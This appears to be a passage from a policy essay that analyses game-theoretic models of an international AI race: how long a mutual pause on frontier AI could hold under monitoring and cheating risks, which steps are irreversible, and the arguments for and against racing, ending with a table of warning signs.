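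### Why a pause has a clock

States could also agree to stop before anyone wins. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), examines how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI if both continued to build data centres. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops while the follower continues, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. If the leader can restart at once, it has those twelve months to respond.

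In the example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. The two states' models stay frozen during the pause, so the visible gap does not change. But a secret project that starts later has more chips from its first day. A project that started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

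To find out when the shrinking window breaks the agreement, Gan puts a value on each outcome. Survival is worth 1 to a state and full strategic control another 4. The two states expect to share control equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The values for each state are then:

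- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- a successful breakout: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

If the other state detects a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the window is w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Deterrence then requires

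mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each state 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from having a pact instead of a race. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

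| Change to the example | Catch-up time the pact needs (months) | Pact holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do as much safety research as the leader | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
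| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Matched safety research extends the pact because it makes cooperation less dangerous. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32%. The same cut would lower the example's 10% risk to 6.8% and raise the pact's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a shorter window is enough.

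Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect because the states can afford twice as much of it. The pause lasts 36 months, and from month 31.8 the follower has too little time left to catch up before the scheduled restart. Month 31.8 is therefore when Gan's game stops applying, not when deterrence fails.

A follower with as much compute as the leader is much harder to deter, even if it is still six months behind. It makes all its progress through its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter it is inversely proportional to that time, so it rises by a factor of 12/4.4, or about 2.7. The two states would not pay for that much monitoring at the original cost. At half the cost they could make a pact, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

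These months come from illustrative inputs in a two-state model and are not forecasts. Gan takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chooses the national values himself, because no evidence guides them. The results also depend on what counts as winning. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier, but in the same example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive and the pact could last much longer.

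Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most either state would pay for.

The threat to restart must be believable too. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe from unpaced development, the leader at first prefers to let the follower win, because restarting would set off a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. Six months of safety research lower that risk enough to make the threat believable. The pact then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

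Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, which would require much better conditions than any in the table. The most direct remedy is to limit new chips as well as training, because growth in compute shrinks the window. This supports Forethought's preference for stopping chip production over making data centres easy to destroy.

### Adding a third state to the clock

Under Gan's payoff formulas, the pact is considerably weaker with three equal states, because each expects a third of the control instead of half. If the risks and costs stay the same, the pact is worth 1.9 to each state and a race 0.6, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2, because the winner takes two rivals' shares. The chance of timely detection must rise from 32% to 50%, and the window must be at least 14.4 months. Only twelve months are available at the start, so the pact never begins.

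If monitoring cost half as much, the three states would need a window of 7.2 months, and the pact would last about 17 or 18 months instead of nearly 32. Even then, the threat behind the pact would be doubtful, because a state that discovered a breakout would have the same expected value, 0.6, whether it restarted its own programme or did nothing.

The calculation assumes that the three states share one inspectorate and its cost. If each state inspected both of the others itself, it would pay twice as much. The pact would last only as long as inspectors could detect any member's breakout in time, so the member able to cheat fastest would determine when it ended for everyone. A coalition of middle powers with plenty of chips and good researchers could therefore shorten the pact even if it was the weakest of the three.

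With more states, more intelligence services are watching for a breakout. If two rival services each had an independent 20% chance of spotting one in time, the chance that at least one of them would is 36%. That is enough to deter cheating with Gan's two-state payoffs but not with three equal states. The watchers might also wait for each other to act on what they found.

### Steps that governments cannot take back

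In Richardson's model, arsenals can shrink as well as grow, but some steps in an AI race are nearly permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in knowledge (better algorithms and entirely new methods). The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that acts autonomously. Barnett considers political obstacles easier to reverse. A government that refuses inspections this year could accept them next year.

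Developing a dangerous model is a large step because models are much easier to run than to train. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting it might not reassure anyone, since a state could not easily prove it had kept no copy.

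Better algorithms could close the window sooner than the earlier figures suggest. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, the dangerous model in our example would fit into a hidden site in about ten months instead of a little over three years.

Negotiations could themselves set off a race. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep using in secret. Freezing chip sales when talks begin would reduce this risk, but the state with fewer chips would probably object.

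Gan counts the time available from the start of a pause, while Barnett argues that it is already running out. The reversibility ratings are judgements, and Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt. But the argument for keeping the option of a halt open applies even to a government that doesn't want one now, as long as tracking chips today is much easier than searching for them later.

### Whether restraint can be rational

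In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. They distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their argument requires the racer to get 2 and the other state 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%, so verification can be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

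The more rivals a state has, the more confident it must be that each will show restraint before it holds back itself. If a single racer is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone else, and rivals decide independently, a state with two rivals needs to think each is more than 33% likely to show restraint. With four rivals, the threshold is 58%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50% for a single rival and 84% for each of four.

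The disagreement with supporters of racing is largely about how much winning is worth compared with the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) measures the winner's advantage, W, on a scale from 0 to 1 and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. To see what those inputs imply, suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, catastrophe 0 and victory 1 + W. A state that races alone expects 0.85(1 + W), which is more than 1 only if W is above 0.18. Below that threshold the states face a trust dilemma, but above it each would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. The threshold rises to 0.67 at a 40% risk, and at 50% no advantage on the scale is large enough.

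Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on leaders believing the danger is real. A government that put the risk at 2% would race for an advantage as small as 0.02. Governments therefore need to agree on the size of the risk nearly as much as on the rules.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar choice for companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each continues, hoping the others will give up first. States with poor verification could do the same, even if all of them wanted to stop.

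*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. The last danger depends on the least careful competitor, so it grows with each state that joins.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are yet in a full race. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government would not do if it thought everything depended on winning. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep calling the competition a race. In Richardson's terms, such talk raises k before anyone has built anything. However, their evidence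 about China comes largely from public behaviour, which would reveal little about a secret programme.

### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. As Rendall and colleagues report, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If the United States held back alone, a less careful state might develop advanced AI first.

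Others have wanted a lead for military reasons. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has since called for pacing the development of frontier AI. Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Katzke and Futerman concede that a cautious government could reach the same conclusion. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the government holds back. If it considers a rival's dominance as bad as extinction, it will race. Verification that lowered its estimate of the rival's chance below 10% would reverse the decision.

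The race models also give Aschenbrenner some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, a larger lead makes the winner safer. In Gan's simulation, a leader that spends the twelve months it has to spare on safety research reduces the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A one-year pause by both states would reduce it to 27%, which is only slightly better.

Some forms of restraint backfire in Gan's simulation. A monthly ceiling on risk that binds only the leader raises the chance of global catastrophe to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. This is a good argument against badly timed domestic limits, but not against an agreement that binds both sides.

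The case for racing is weakest on what happens after someone wins. Gan's 29% chance of catastrophe assumes that the danger from the follower ends as soon as the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader disables the follower's project. If the follower can carry on, the chance rises to 94%. With a two-year mutual pause, it rises from 7% to 79%, so a pause needs a plan for what follows it. But racing makes the world safe only if the winner can stop everyone else, which would end the patchwork.

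Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could produce a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety. A lead is useful because it gives a government time for that work, but a government that expects to lose the race if it slows down will never use the time. So the argument for having a lead is stronger than the argument for racing to get one.

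### Warning signs

Outsiders can observe most of the variables in these models, at least roughly.

| What to watch | Variable | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spending after a rival's announcement | k, the strength of reaction | Each reply is larger than the last |
| Who pays for AI projects | a, the restraint from cost | Governments cover losses that investors would refuse |
| New national or coalition projects at the frontier | n, the number of states in the race | Existing rivals raise spending in reply to the newcomer |
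| Growth in chip stocks during a pause | Response window, w | Compute doubles in three months instead of six |
| The follower's own chips and original methods | Share of progress from diffusion | It keeps pace without copying |
| Inspectors' access | Cost of monitoring | Visits take longer or need more negotiation |
| Time between a finding and a response | Time needed to restart | A confirmed breach leads to months of talks |
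| Time spent on safety tests | Safety level in *Racing to the Precipice* | Developers shorten tests when a rival is close |
| How leaders describe second place | Enmity, e, or winner's advantage, W | They call it the same as defeat |

A rise in spending is weak evidence of an arms race by itself, because a government may be buying chips for its hospitals. Timing is more informative. If budgets rise soon after rivals' announcements, and each round of increases takes longer to die down than the last, a − (n − 1)k is probably approaching zero. In Gan's example, slow responses also shorten the pact, by about four months for each month of delay in restarting.

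The signs were mixed in late 2026. President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests he believed the winner would gain a very large advantage. American approvals of chip sales to China suggested otherwise. By Epoch AI's figure, new computing capacity doubles every nine months, compared with six in Gan's example, which would leave more time to respond under a pact. But China's growing ability to make its own chips would shorten that time if China came to rely less on American methods.

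Governments should respond earliest to signs of steps they can't reverse. They can restore an inspector's access or a cancelled safety test within weeks, but they could probably never recall a published model that was able to do AI research by itself. If tests showed that a model was close to having that ability, governments would be justified in holding emergency talks before its release.
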